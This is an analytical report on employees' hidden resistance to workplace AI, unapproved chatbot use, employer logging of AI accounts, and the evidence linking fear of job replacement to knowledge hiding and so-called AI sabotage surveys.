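# Covert employee resistance, unapproved AI use and the gaps they leave in oversight

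## Approved tools, unapproved tools and what an employer can see

Many employers now give their staff an AI assistant, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, and set rules about which other AI products staff may use for work. Some employees quietly avoid the assistant or work against it, and many use AI products that the employer has not approved. Both practices give the employer a wrong idea of who uses AI, for what, and with whose data.

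In an ordinary case, an analyst at a consulting firm has the company's AI assistant on her laptop but doesn't use it. She has to summarise a client's spreadsheet by four o'clock, so she opens a chatbot in her browser, signs in with her own account, pastes in the file, tidies up the answer and sends it to her manager without telling anyone how she produced it. The client's figures are now in an account that the firm can't open. The firm's dashboard lists her as a licence holder who hasn't logged in this month, and somebody will probably conclude that she doesn't use AI.

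Her behaviour is common. According to an MIT study reported by Fortune (2025), workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while 40% of companies have official subscriptions.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Shadow IT is the older and wider term. *Shadow IT* (Silic and Back, 2014) applies it to any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside an organisation without formal approval from the IT department, such as a private cloud folder full of work files. Shadow AI is the same thing with AI systems. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI software on company computers, quotes Silic and co-authors, who define it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". Unapproved AI use is a plainer name for using an AI system for work without the employer's authorisation.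 It includes using a personal account on a brand the employer has approved. The analyst's firm, for example, may well be paying for the enterprise version of the chatbot she opened.

An approved tool is an AI system that the employer has authorised for the work in question. Approval therefore applies to a tool and a task together, and its limits are unclear. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. One described staff who used approved technology, on data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Another gave the example of an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay, although nobody had broken an access rule. Vendors also switch on new AI features in products that a company already owns, so a product can pass review and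 later gain abilities that nobody reviewed.

Most of the use described in these interviews was chat. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, usually with its user's access rights. Canale and Soulis adopt a working definition with three parts: a connection to a model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools for carrying them out, such as a browser or a command line. The difference matters to an employer because an agent on an employee's laptop may be able to open any file the employee can, whereas a chatbot receives only what the employee pastes into it. The Australian managers reported no unapproved agents between December 2025 and April 2026, though some conceded that they could not see what happened on personal devices.

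### The same chatbot under two accounts

An enterprise account and a personal account can look nearly identical on screen and use the same model, but the arrangements around them differ a good deal.

According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, the employer's own agreement with OpenAI governs an account that the employer administers, and OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy do not apply while the employee is signed in to it. They do apply to a personal account. The type of account therefore affects whether OpenAI can use conversations to train later models. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists data sharing as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though users can turn it off, whereas OpenAI does not by default train on content from Business or Enterprise workspaces. So whether the client's spreadsheet can help to train a future model depends on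 a setting in the analyst's private account, which her employer cannot inspect.

Retention, meaning how long the provider keeps the data, differs less between personal and company accounts than one might expect. On either kind of account, a saved chat normally stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days for permanent deletion after that, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Under OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), the owner of an Enterprise workspace can also set a retention period for everyone, with a minimum of 90 days, but nobody at the firm can do this for a personal account. Under *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, consumer chats stay for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Neither period applies to Anthropic's commercial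 services. If the client later asks the firm to delete its data, the firm has to rely on the analyst to remember what she pasted and where.

The widest gap between work and personal accounts is in logging, because the vendor gives the employer records only of the work account. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) introduced the Compliance API, an interface through which an employer's software can collect time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files. In December 2025 OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic has a similar interface. The sample entry in its *Compliance API* contains the time, the employee's email address, the network address, the browser, the type of event (here, the start of a new chat) and an identifier for the chat, whose text the employer can then retrieve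 with the right key. Microsoft logs both prompts and responses when an employee uses Copilot Chat with a work account, and the employer's IT administrator can search them.

But an approved account does not guarantee that the employer is collecting any of it. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only one person in an Enterprise organisation, the Primary Owner, can turn the interface on. Without it, an employer can still download an audit log, but the log omits chat content, and Anthropic's separate analytics service supplies only aggregated usage and cost. Two firms could therefore have the same contract and product, but only the one that had turned the interface on could reconstruct what the analyst asked on a given day.

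Work accounts also let an employer control who has access and for how long. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a single company login for work accounts and, on the Enterprise plan, the automatic creation and removal of accounts. When an employee resigns, the firm can close the work account that day, but the employee keeps any personal account and its history. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that when someone pastes customer data into a public chatbot, "you'll have customers sitting in your history".

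Some cases fall between the two kinds of account, so who pays for a subscription is a poor guide to what the employer can see. Microsoft allows people who pay for their own Copilot subscription to use it on work files. The work account still controls access to the file, the employer can audit what Copilot does with it, and administrators can block this use. An account that someone opened privately with a work email address can also come under the employer's control if the employer later claims the email domain. OpenAI warns that an administrator may then gain access to the data in the account.

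### Approval and a true record

Research on shadow IT already makes half of the distinction needed for these cases. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews the literature on technology that departments buy or run for themselves. It calls this shadow IT when a department does it covertly, and business-managed IT when a department does it in alignment with the IT organisation. The distinction matters in practice because some ways of governing overt systems don't work for a system that the IT department doesn't know about.

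An employer can also be badly wrong about approved tools. For any behaviour, it helps to ask separately whether the employer has approved the tool for this work and whether the employer's record of its use is true. "Record" here includes software logs, licence counts, what employees tell their managers, and what everyone believes about who or what produced a document.

| | The employer's record is true | The employer's record is false or incomplete |
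|---|---|---|
| **Approved tool** | Ordinary use; refusal that the employee admits | Refusal behind a pretence of use; sabotage; inflated use; concealed use |
| **Unapproved tool** | Open unapproved use | Hidden unapproved use |

An employee who refuses to use the assistant leaves an empty log, which is accurate. The record becomes false when she claims to be using the assistant, or when the firm counts every licence as a user. Even an accurate log doesn't show why she refused, which is often what a manager most needs to know.

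Quiet refusal belongs to a wider family, covert resistance, which means opposing an employer's AI plans without saying so. Knowledge hiding, the deliberate withholding of knowledge that a colleague or employer has asked for, can be part of it and need not involve touching the tool at all. A specialist whose employer wants her pricing method written down for the assistant might simply leave out the half that matters. Sabotage goes further. It is a deliberate act meant to make an approved tool fail or look worse, such as feeding it bad data before a trial. The usage log of that trial could be complete and the employer would still draw a false conclusion from it about the tool. (Surveys often use the word "sabotage" for much milder conduct.)

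Conversely, a dashboard overstates adoption when it counts AI activity that employees generate only to meet a usage target.

Concealment means hiding from a manager or client that AI did part of the work, whether or not the employer approved the tool. If the tool was approved, the security team may have every prompt an analyst used to write a memo, while her manager believes she wrote it herself.

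Open use of unapproved tools is quite normal. Some of the Australian operators knew that staff were using public chatbots and tolerated it for the time being. One manager expected to block them only "after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Such an employer has a data protection problem, perhaps a serious one, but it isn't being deceived as the analyst's employer is. The grid classifies acts, and one person's acts can fall in different parts of it. The analyst might use the chatbot secretly on Monday and run pointless prompts through the company assistant on Friday because her team's usage figures are due.

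### Monitoring, oversight and coverage

Monitoring is the technical collection of records about which AI tools people use, who uses them and with what data. Oversight is the wider ability of responsible people to know how AI is used, judge that use and correct it. Monitoring contributes to oversight, but a firm can monitor extensively and still have little oversight. It might store every prompt but assign nobody to read them. It might also know that employees are sending documents to a chatbot but not what the answers are for, which is roughly how Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe what their organisations knew about public AI tools.

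The same researchers use the term "assurance boundary" for the logs, access controls, governance processes and other systems and controls that keep an organisation's data flows and decisions observable and auditable. They argue that when AI work happens outside this boundary, an organisation can formally comply with its regulations but be unable to show how a document was produced, what data went into it or who is responsible for it.

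Coverage is the share of real AI use that appears in the employer's records, and it depends heavily on whether one counts people, tasks or only sensitive tasks. Suppose that 80 people at a hypothetical firm use AI for work in a given month and 60 of them appear in the logs. Coverage by people is 75%. If those 80 people complete 4,000 tasks with AI and the logs contain 1,600 of them, coverage by tasks is 40%. If 200 of the tasks involve client data and the logs contain 20 of those, coverage of sensitive tasks is 10%. A firm that knew only the 75% figure would greatly overestimate how much of its AI use it could see. Coverage of sensitive tasks could just as easily be higher than coverage of all tasks, since careful employees may reserve the approved tool for client data.

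Coverage has two weaknesses as a measure. The denominator is all real use, including whatever people hide, so an employer can only estimate it. Coverage also doesn't account for false entries, only missing ones. If a firm's logs contained every real use of AI, plus a great deal of activity that employees generated to hit a target, the record would be misleading even though coverage was perfect.

### The claim about fear

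Fear of replacement is an employee's expectation that AI will take over their job or reduce their value to the employer. A common claim is that this fear drives both resistance to approved tools and the use of unapproved ones. An employee who thinks the company assistant is there to learn her job has a motive to avoid using it or to keep her expertise to herself. She also has a motive to use AI where her employer can't watch, because a log showing that a chatbot does half her work could be used to justify cutting jobs. The same person can have both motives at once, so an analyst who ignores the approved chatbot and uses an unapproved one would fit the claim.

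Employees may use unapproved AI because they prefer it to the official tools, not because they fear for their jobs. The MIT report behind the Fortune figures quotes a corporate lawyer who, according to the Law Gazette, preferred a $20-a-month consumer AI product to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her organisation had installed. The managers in the Australian study mostly attributed unapproved use to pressure to get work done, easy access to public tools, and slow or limited official ones, and they stressed that it was rarely malicious. Their testimony is only moderate evidence against fear as an explanation, because they were senior people describing the motives of others, and an employee who fears for her job is unlikely to confide in the executives who might cut it.

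Unapproved use continued at several of these organisations after an approved tool arrived, but this is also weak evidence of fear, because habit or an approved tool that isn't very good would have the same effect. A better test would be an approved tool as capable and convenient as the public one. An analyst who had used her own chatbot for speed or quality should then gradually return to the company's. One who was hiding how much of her job a machine can do would have no reason to switch, and better logging would give her another reason not to.

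## How fear of replacement changes what employees share and reveal

Fear of replacement will keep an analyst using her private chatbot only if she believes two things. The first is that AI threatens her job or her value to the firm. The second is that something under her control protects her, such as knowledge nobody else has or the impression that her work takes a lot of effort. Together, these beliefs give her a reason to leave her best methods out of the shared files, or to let her manager think a ten-minute summary took all afternoon. An employee who expects to lose her job whatever she does has much less reason to hide anything.

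Psychologists often explain this with conservation of resources theory, which holds that people try to keep what they value and become defensive when they expect to lose it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When robot knocks, knowledge locks*, apply the theory to expertise, arguing that sharing knowledge reduces an employee's advantage over others, so a threatened employee will tend to keep what she knows to herself. Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From Synergy to Strain*, use cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that people respond to how they interpret a situation. Two colleagues with the same assistant may therefore behave quite differently if one sees it as help and the other sees it as a competitor.

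An analyst has more at stake in sharing a method when the firm can build it into an AI system, because the firm can then use it in every job, while a colleague who learns it can use it in only one. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) studies the decision to share by asking knowledge workers to review materials derived from their own work and choose what an AI system may reuse.

### Whether to reveal AI use

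An employee who has used AI for a piece of work can say so or keep quiet. If she says so, she may get credit for her efficiency and some support, such as training or a better licence. She may also lose esteem, get more work to fill the time she saved, or show her manager that software can do her job. It makes sense for her to reveal her AI use when

credit + support > lost esteem + extra work + (added risk of losing the job × cost of losing it)

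Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst values the credit and support at $3,000 a year and puts the lost esteem and the extra work at $1,000 each. Speaking up would then gain her $1,000, while losing her job would cost her $50,000. She should speak up only if she thinks it would raise her risk of losing the job by less than two percentage points, so even a slight fear of replacement could keep her quiet.

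But she might also keep quiet without any such fear. If she values the lost esteem at $2,500, she loses more than she gains by revealing her AI use, even when she is certain that her job is safe. Concealment alone is therefore weak evidence of fear.

The risk that matters here is the part that depends on what she reveals. Someone can be convinced that AI will take her job in five years and still think that telling her manager about today's memo makes no difference. The comparison also leaves out drawbacks that apply only in particular cases. Revealing the use of an unapproved tool means admitting she broke the rules, while keeping quiet has a drawback too if her manager is likely to find out anyway.

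### "AI awareness" and knowledge hiding

Most research on fear and withholding uses a measure called "AI awareness", which usually means an employee's belief that AI could replace her or reduce the value of her work. It has little to do with how much she knows about AI. The standard questionnaire, by Brougham and Haar, has four statements such as "I think my job could be replaced by AI".

Li and Sun (2026), in *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance*, used a newer approach that separates seeing AI as a challenge from seeing it as a hindrance. One challenge item reads "The job uncertainty generated from AI will help me to learn a lot", while a hindrance item ends "will restrict my capability". In a sample of 369 employees of manufacturing firms, people reported adapting better to changes at work the more they saw AI as a challenge, and worse the more they saw it as a hindrance.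 Employees can evidently recognise that AI makes their jobs uncertain without becoming defensive.

In research on knowledge hiding, a colleague usually asks an employee for information, and the employee might give a wrong or delayed answer, pretend not to know, or cite a confidentiality rule. Besides the studies by Liu, Lin and colleagues and by Li, Liao and colleagues, surveys linking knowledge hiding to AI include Kim and Kim (2024), *Unemployment risk perception and knowledge hiding under the disruption of artificial intelligence*, and Liu, Gao and Yu (2026), *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*. In the table, a mediator is a variable through which the cause may affect the outcome, and a moderator is a variable that makes the effect stronger or weaker.

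| Study | Sample and design | Main result | Mediator | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 402 employees, South Korea; three time points | More job insecurity due to AI went with more hiding | Lower psychological safety | Confidence in learning AI weakened the effect |
| *Unemployment risk perception and knowledge hiding* | 274 respondents; two surveys about two weeks apart | Higher perceived risk of unemployment went with more hiding | A sense that the employer has broken its unwritten obligations | Mindfulness weakened the effect |
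| Liu, Lin and colleagues | 311 employees, China; two surveys two weeks apart | AI awareness predicted hiding (0.36) | Lower psychological availability | Good fit with the employer's values weakened the effect |
| Li, Liao and colleagues | 348 employees, China; three surveys in June 2025 | Working with AI predicted insecurity (0.28), which predicted hiding (0.23) | Job insecurity | Trust in AI weakened the effect |
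| Liu, Gao and Yu | 428 knowledge workers, Shanghai; three surveys two weeks apart | AI use predicted hiding (0.10) and sharing (0.34) | Job insecurity for hiding, self-efficacy for sharing | A competitive climate strengthened both paths |

All five surveys found a link in the same direction, and Liu, Gao and Yu cite two more from South Korea, with 346 and 365 employees, in which job insecurity was associated with more knowledge hiding. The strength of the link varies more. It is strongest in the survey by Liu, Lin and colleagues, where the simple correlation between AI awareness and hiding was 0.40, so differences in AI awareness could statistically account for about 16% of the variation in hiding. The proposed mediator, psychological availability (an employee's sense that she has the physical, emotional and mental resources her work needs), accounted for only about a quarter of the effect,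 leaving most of the association unexplained.

There are also reasons to treat that survey with caution. The average respondent scored 3.6 out of 5 on a hiding scale with items such as agreeing to help and then giving incorrect information, which would be a remarkably high level of admitted deceit. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about the reliability of several scales.

The survey by Li, Liao and colleagues gives a much smaller estimate. They recruited firms in information technology, finance and manufacturing through professional contacts, and employees chose whether to take part. The path from working with AI to hiding, through insecurity, was only 0.06. They also report a path of 0.28 for employees with low trust in AI and 0.13 for those with high trust, though the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is hard to see how both can be larger than the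 overall estimate. Trust may well soften the threat, but these numbers deserve little weight.

The Shanghai survey has the most mixed results, because Liu, Gao and Yu asked about sharing knowledge as well as hiding it. People who used generative AI more reported somewhat more hiding and considerably more sharing. AI use went with greater job insecurity, which went with hiding, and also with greater confidence in one's own abilities, which went with sharing. The two indirect paths were about the same size and cancelled out. A survey limited to insecurity and hiding would have missed the link with sharing. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because the sample item for sharing is about whether colleagues in the team share their expertise, while the one for hiding is about the respondent's own reluctance.

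None of these designs can show that fear causes hiding. Spacing the questionnaires two weeks apart makes a passing mood less likely to affect all the answers, but the researchers measured hiding only once, so they could not see whether it rose after fear did. An employee who distrusts her employer may both expect to be replaced and keep things to herself. Someone who already hoards knowledge may also feel less secure because her colleagues have stopped helping her. The mediators don't rule out these explanations, because a statistical path from fear through insecurity to hiding can appear even when something else drives all three.

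The surveys also rely on people to report their own misconduct, and nobody checked what respondents had withheld. Hiding something from a colleague differs from hiding it from an employer's AI system. The Shanghai questionnaire comes closest to measuring the second, with an item about reluctance to turn personal knowledge into organisational knowledge.

Asking people directly about their motives produces a higher figure, but the evidence is no stronger. According to HCAMag's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity*, 35% of 4,000 workers in a four-country survey by the software company Adaptavist said they were hoarding knowledge for fear of being replaced. People can be wrong about why they do things, and it is easy to agree with a motive that the survey question supplies.

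### What happens when an evaluator can see AI use

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about a different fear. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and the workers knew that the firm would use an HR specialist's ratings to help decide which 30% of them to invite back at double the pay.

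Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. After each choice, the worker saw a recommendation from an AI model, which Almog had truthfully described as 85% accurate. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original choice or switch.

Almog randomly assigned the workers to three groups of about 150. One group learned that the HR specialist would see only their final accuracy. The other two learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted task again, so those who wanted to be rehired had good reason to take good advice.

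Workers nonetheless took less of the AI's advice when the specialist could see them taking it. They switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. They didn't become more selective about the advice either. When Almog simulated the private group rejecting a random 14% of the advice it had accepted, that group's gain from AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible groups. A worker who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85%, well above the average in any group.

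Almog describes the decision as a cutoff. If only accuracy counts, a worker should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's reliability, here 85%. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, the cutoff becomes

κ − λ

where κ is the AI's reliability and λ is the penalty, measured in accuracy. With a penalty of 10 percentage points, for example, she would keep her own answer whenever she was more than 75% sure of it, and lose some accuracy each time her confidence lay between 75% and 85%. The same model predicts the opposite mistake where managers reward visible AI use, because workers would then accept advice that they should reject.

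One attempt to remove the penalty failed. Workers in one of the visible groups also read that the firm had assured the HR specialist that they had been carefully screened and had a good record. Almog expected this to shrink the effect, but these workers relied on AI as little as those in the other visible group. Many said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, so they used less AI to try to meet them.

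To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback on their profiles. Confidence in their own judgement was the choice of 11.9% of the private group and 25.8% of the visible groups, who were told that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both, but fewer chose it in the visible groups (48.7%) than in the private group (57.3%). The instructions had reminded the visible groups that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, so part of the difference may reflect that prompt.

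The workers' expectation of a penalty looks reasonable, given how they rated each other. Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to rate 20 profiles, and paid them partly according to how accurately a matched worker then performed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more uses of AI advice therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of this penalty may be reasonable, since a worker who reached 80% accuracy with fewer switches probably had more correct answers initially. But if an HR specialist scored people the same way, the best cutoff for a worker would drop from 85% to 49%, and the worker would reject much good advice.

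Almog's experiment measures fear of looking unsure of one's judgement and provides very little evidence about fear of replacement. The workers were competing with one another for another half-hour of work alongside the same AI, and none of the traits they could choose expressed the worry that AI could do their job. They also had no way to use the AI secretly, and they gave up some of its benefit. The analyst can keep that benefit by using AI without telling anyone.

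*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a similar penalty in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and observers did see them that way. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, adds that observers judged AI users more harshly than people who got help from a colleague or from other software, and that the penalty can reduce someone's chances of being hired. Reif told PsyPost that the idea came from employees who hesitated to use generative AI because of the social dynamics around it, rather than any particular complaint about its output.

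Employees who are open about using AI in the hope of getting support may receive less of it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that colleagues give less help to someone who works with AI, partly because they see that person as dependent on it. Customers can also react badly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants viewed fictitious advertisements for family doctors and rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did. An employee deciding whether to speak up could therefore realistically expect to lose esteem. That risk could explain a good deal of concealment, even in a firm where nobody expects to lose a job.

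### Whether the fear of replacement has a basis

Some recent evidence suggests that AI is already hurting workers' pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a July study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed to AI if people already do at least half of its tasks with Claude, according to estimates from Anthropic. From 2023 onwards, real wages in the highly exposed occupations fell by about 6.7% relative to the rest, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay growth instead of layoffs.

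That result is fragile. Only 11 occupations count as highly exposed. The effect shrinks to 1.9% when Edlich and Slok lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, and to 1.7%, which is no longer significant, when they raise it to 0.6. If AI were pushing wages down, one would expect the most exposed occupations to show the largest effect. Raising the threshold removes only four occupations from the exposed group, including software testers and financial analysts, so the headline figure must depend heavily on those four. The study's appendix also shows real wages falling for computer programmers but rising 2% to 3% for customer service representatives and data entry keyers, who are among the most exposed. Edlich and Slok warn that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected the results.

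Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had published a more reassuring analysis shortly before. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory pointed to US unemployment of 4.2% in June and found no relative rise in unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been among the most outspoken in warning of job losses. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and an employee who fears replacement may have believed him.

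The two analyses can both be right, as Lichtenberg notes in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), because unemployment can stay flat while relative pay falls. Both are also consistent with harm to people early in their careers. McCrory found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, and a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. The brief describes AI as one possible cause. However, reduced hiring first hurts applicants, not the employees who decide what to reveal at work.

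On the evidence up to mid-2026, most employees have little reason to expect imminent dismissal because of AI, and somewhat more reason to worry about pay and future openings. National averages may not reassure the analyst much, since she cares about her own team and about the next few years, when AI will probably become much more capable. Her fear can change her behaviour whether or not it is well founded.

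### How well the evidence supports each link

The causal evidence is about how others judge people who use AI. Almog's experiment shows that people can use AI less when an evaluator can see that they use it, and the experiments by Reif and colleagues show that observers think less of people who use AI. Both support the idea that employees have something to lose by being open, but neither involves a threat to replace anyone.

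Several samples, nearly all from China and South Korea, show a correlation between feeling threatened by AI and withholding knowledge. The correlation ranges from modest to very small, and it doesn't establish that feeling threatened causes people to withhold knowledge. Self-reported motives don't establish this either, even though 30% of self-described saboteurs in one survey gave fear of losing their jobs to AI as their main reason.

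None of the five knowledge-hiding surveys asked employees whether they thought their knowledge protected them, or whether sharing it would make them easier to replace, so this explanation for why fear of replacement leads to knowledge hiding is untested. The studies also didn't test whether that fear leads people to conceal their use of AI, which is the part of the claim that matters most for the employer's records.

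An employer could test this by giving a random half of its teams a credible guarantee that nobody will lose their job because of what they reveal about AI, then comparing how much AI use each half discloses. Almog's reassurance failed, but it addressed workers' reputation and did not change their job security, so its failure is weak evidence of how such a guarantee would work.

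## Surveys of employees who say they sabotage workplace AI

Without an experiment of that kind, people who argue that fear drives hidden behaviour often cite surveys. The figure they cite most is that roughly 30% of employees admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. It comes from Writer, which sells software for building AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) put the share at 31%. Writer (2026) put it at 29% overall and 44% among Gen Z employees.

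Workplace Intelligence's 2025 survey covered only employees who were already using generative AI at work, so it did not count people who had never used an AI tool and never intended to as saboteurs. An analyst who pasted a client's spreadsheet into her own chatbot would probably have counted as one, even if she only wanted to finish work sooner.

### Who answered

The fieldwork dates for the earlier edition come from Writer's accompanying press release, *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025).

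| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 29 November to 24 December 2024 | 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 |
| Employees | 800 | 1,200 |
| Senior executives | 800 | 1,200 |
| Countries | US | US, UK, Ireland, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany |
| Employees who "sabotage" | 31% | 29% |
| Of these, share who named fear for their job | 28% | 30% |

Writer has published two different lists of countries for its 2026 survey. The table uses the list in the press release. The report's download page, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), lists Australia instead of Ireland and the Benelux countries.

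Managers and team leads made up about 42% of the "employees" in 2025 and half in 2026. In both years, the whole group worked in finance, human resources, legal, marketing, sales or customer support, so none were software developers.

The non-users missing from Writer's survey are a large group. In a February 2026 Gallup survey, about half of US employees said they used AI once a year or not at all (Hoodline, 2026, citing the Associated Press). Many of them presumably have no AI tool at work or no use for one, but that half also includes anyone who refuses AI completely. The people Writer counts as refusing to use AI are therefore people who refuse some tools or tasks but use AI for others.

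Gallup's survey also has a much better sample. It covered 23,717 employed adults from a panel that Gallup recruits at random, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Writer's 2025 report contains no margin of error and no account of how Workplace Intelligence found its respondents. The fall from 31% to 29% between Writer's surveys is weak evidence of a real change, because even if both samples had been random, chance could easily produce a two-point gap between groups of 800 and 1,200 people.

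The apparent rise among Gen Z is also uncertain. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% with 41% a year earlier. But the text of the 2025 report gives the 41% for Millennials and Gen Z combined, while the press release and a graphic in the report give it for Gen Z alone.

Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its 2025 report has boxes headed "The Writer advantage", one of which says that employees who use Writer's product are nearly twice as likely to be "AI champions", and it ends with an invitation to schedule a demo. Writer's testimonial in Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project describes their joint work as "campaigns". This doesn't mean that anyone invented the answers, but a sponsor has most influence over which questions to ask and what to call the results. A company that sells approved tools has reason to prefer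 the word "sabotage", which is much more alarming than "unapproved use".

### What counted as sabotage

Writer's 2025 report lists the top ways workers were "retaliating": 27% had entered company information into an AI tool their employer hadn't approved, 20% were using AI tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had known of an AI security leak without reporting it. About one in ten said they were doing at least one of four other things: tampering with performance metrics to make AI look bad, producing low-quality output on purpose, refusing to use AI tools or their output, or refusing AI training.

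These are almost certainly percentages of all 800 employees and not of the 31%. Everyone in the 31% should have done at least one thing on the list, so percentages of that group would have to add up to at least 100, and 27, 20, 16 and 10 make only 73. (If "one in ten" applied to each of the four acts separately, the total would be 103, which works only if hardly anyone had done two things.)

If Writer counted anyone who had done at least one of these things, at least two-thirds of the 31% had only used unapproved tools, kept quiet about a leak, or both. The 31% comes to 248 people. About 216 employees had put company information into an unapproved tool. About 80 had tampered, produced poor work on purpose, or refused tools or training, which leaves at least 168 of the 248 who had not.

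At least two-thirds of the employees whom Writer described as sabotaging their company's AI strategy said they were optimistic about it. Nine in ten employees in the same survey said they were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI, which leaves about 80 who weren't. Even if all 80 were among those Writer described as sabotaging the strategy, they would make up no more than a third of that group.

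Unapproved AI use and silence about a leak can both do serious harm and leave the employer with false records. But unlike a saboteur, who wants the AI to fail, an employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot usually wants it to work. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* treats such use as a breach of policy. Some employees may not realise they are breaking a rule. In a survey by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help employees use other software, 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer approved.

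This was hard to see from the 2025 press release. Its only example of sabotage was refusing to use AI tools or outputs, which belongs to the one-in-ten group. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* gave the breakdown and described the behaviour more cautiously, as something that "could be classed as sabotage", but its headline presented the sabotage as fact.

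It is unclear whether the definition of sabotage changed in 2026, because Writer's press release, summary and download page all omit the wording of the question. The press release gives examples of sabotage, such as entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of training and ignoring company guidelines on AI. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, also lists ignoring guidelines, which wasn't among the behaviours in the 2025 report and could cover a wide range of behaviour.

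Writer seems to have counted saboteurs differently in 2025 and 2026. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, more than the 29% counted as saboteurs. At least 6% of employees, or about 72 people, must therefore have shared such information without being counted. In 2025, sharing company information with an unapproved tool was apparently enough to count as sabotage.

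There are at least two possible explanations for this. A public tool can also be approved, so sharing data with it may break no rule. Or Workplace Intelligence may have asked people directly whether they were working against the company's AI strategy, and many who had pasted in company data reasonably said no. In that case, the 29% would measure intent better than the 31% did, and the two figures would be similar partly by coincidence.

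A Korean news report, *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요* ("I pretend on purpose that I can't use AI") (이, 2026), describes how the research company Gartner divides "AI sabotage" into three types. Some employees pretend to go along with AI, or pretend to be bad at it, while working as before. Others distort prompts or leave out data so that the results are poor. The third type, which Writer also counts as sabotage, is secret use of unapproved AI tools. An employer that adds these together combines people who want AI to fail with people who may be among its keenest users.

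### How many were afraid for their jobs

Workplace Intelligence asked the self-described saboteurs for their main reasons, and the share who didn't want AI to take over their job was 28% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. As a share of all employees in the survey, that gives:

2025: 0.28 × 31% = 8.7%

2026: 0.30 × 29% = 8.7%

About 9% of the employees surveyed each year both admitted to "sabotage" and gave fear for their job as a reason. That is around 70 people in the first survey and 104 in the second.

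Fear of job loss was also seldom the only reason. The eight reasons in the 2025 report add up to 200%, so the average respondent chose about two. The most common was that AI diminished the employee's value or creativity (33%). Security problems and low-quality company tools each got 28%, the same as fear of job loss, followed by extra workload (24%), a badly executed strategy (22%), the view that AI is biased and unethical (20%) and dislike of change (17%). In 2026, security came second with 28%, while diminished value and a badly executed strategy each got 26% (Angelo, 2026, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*).

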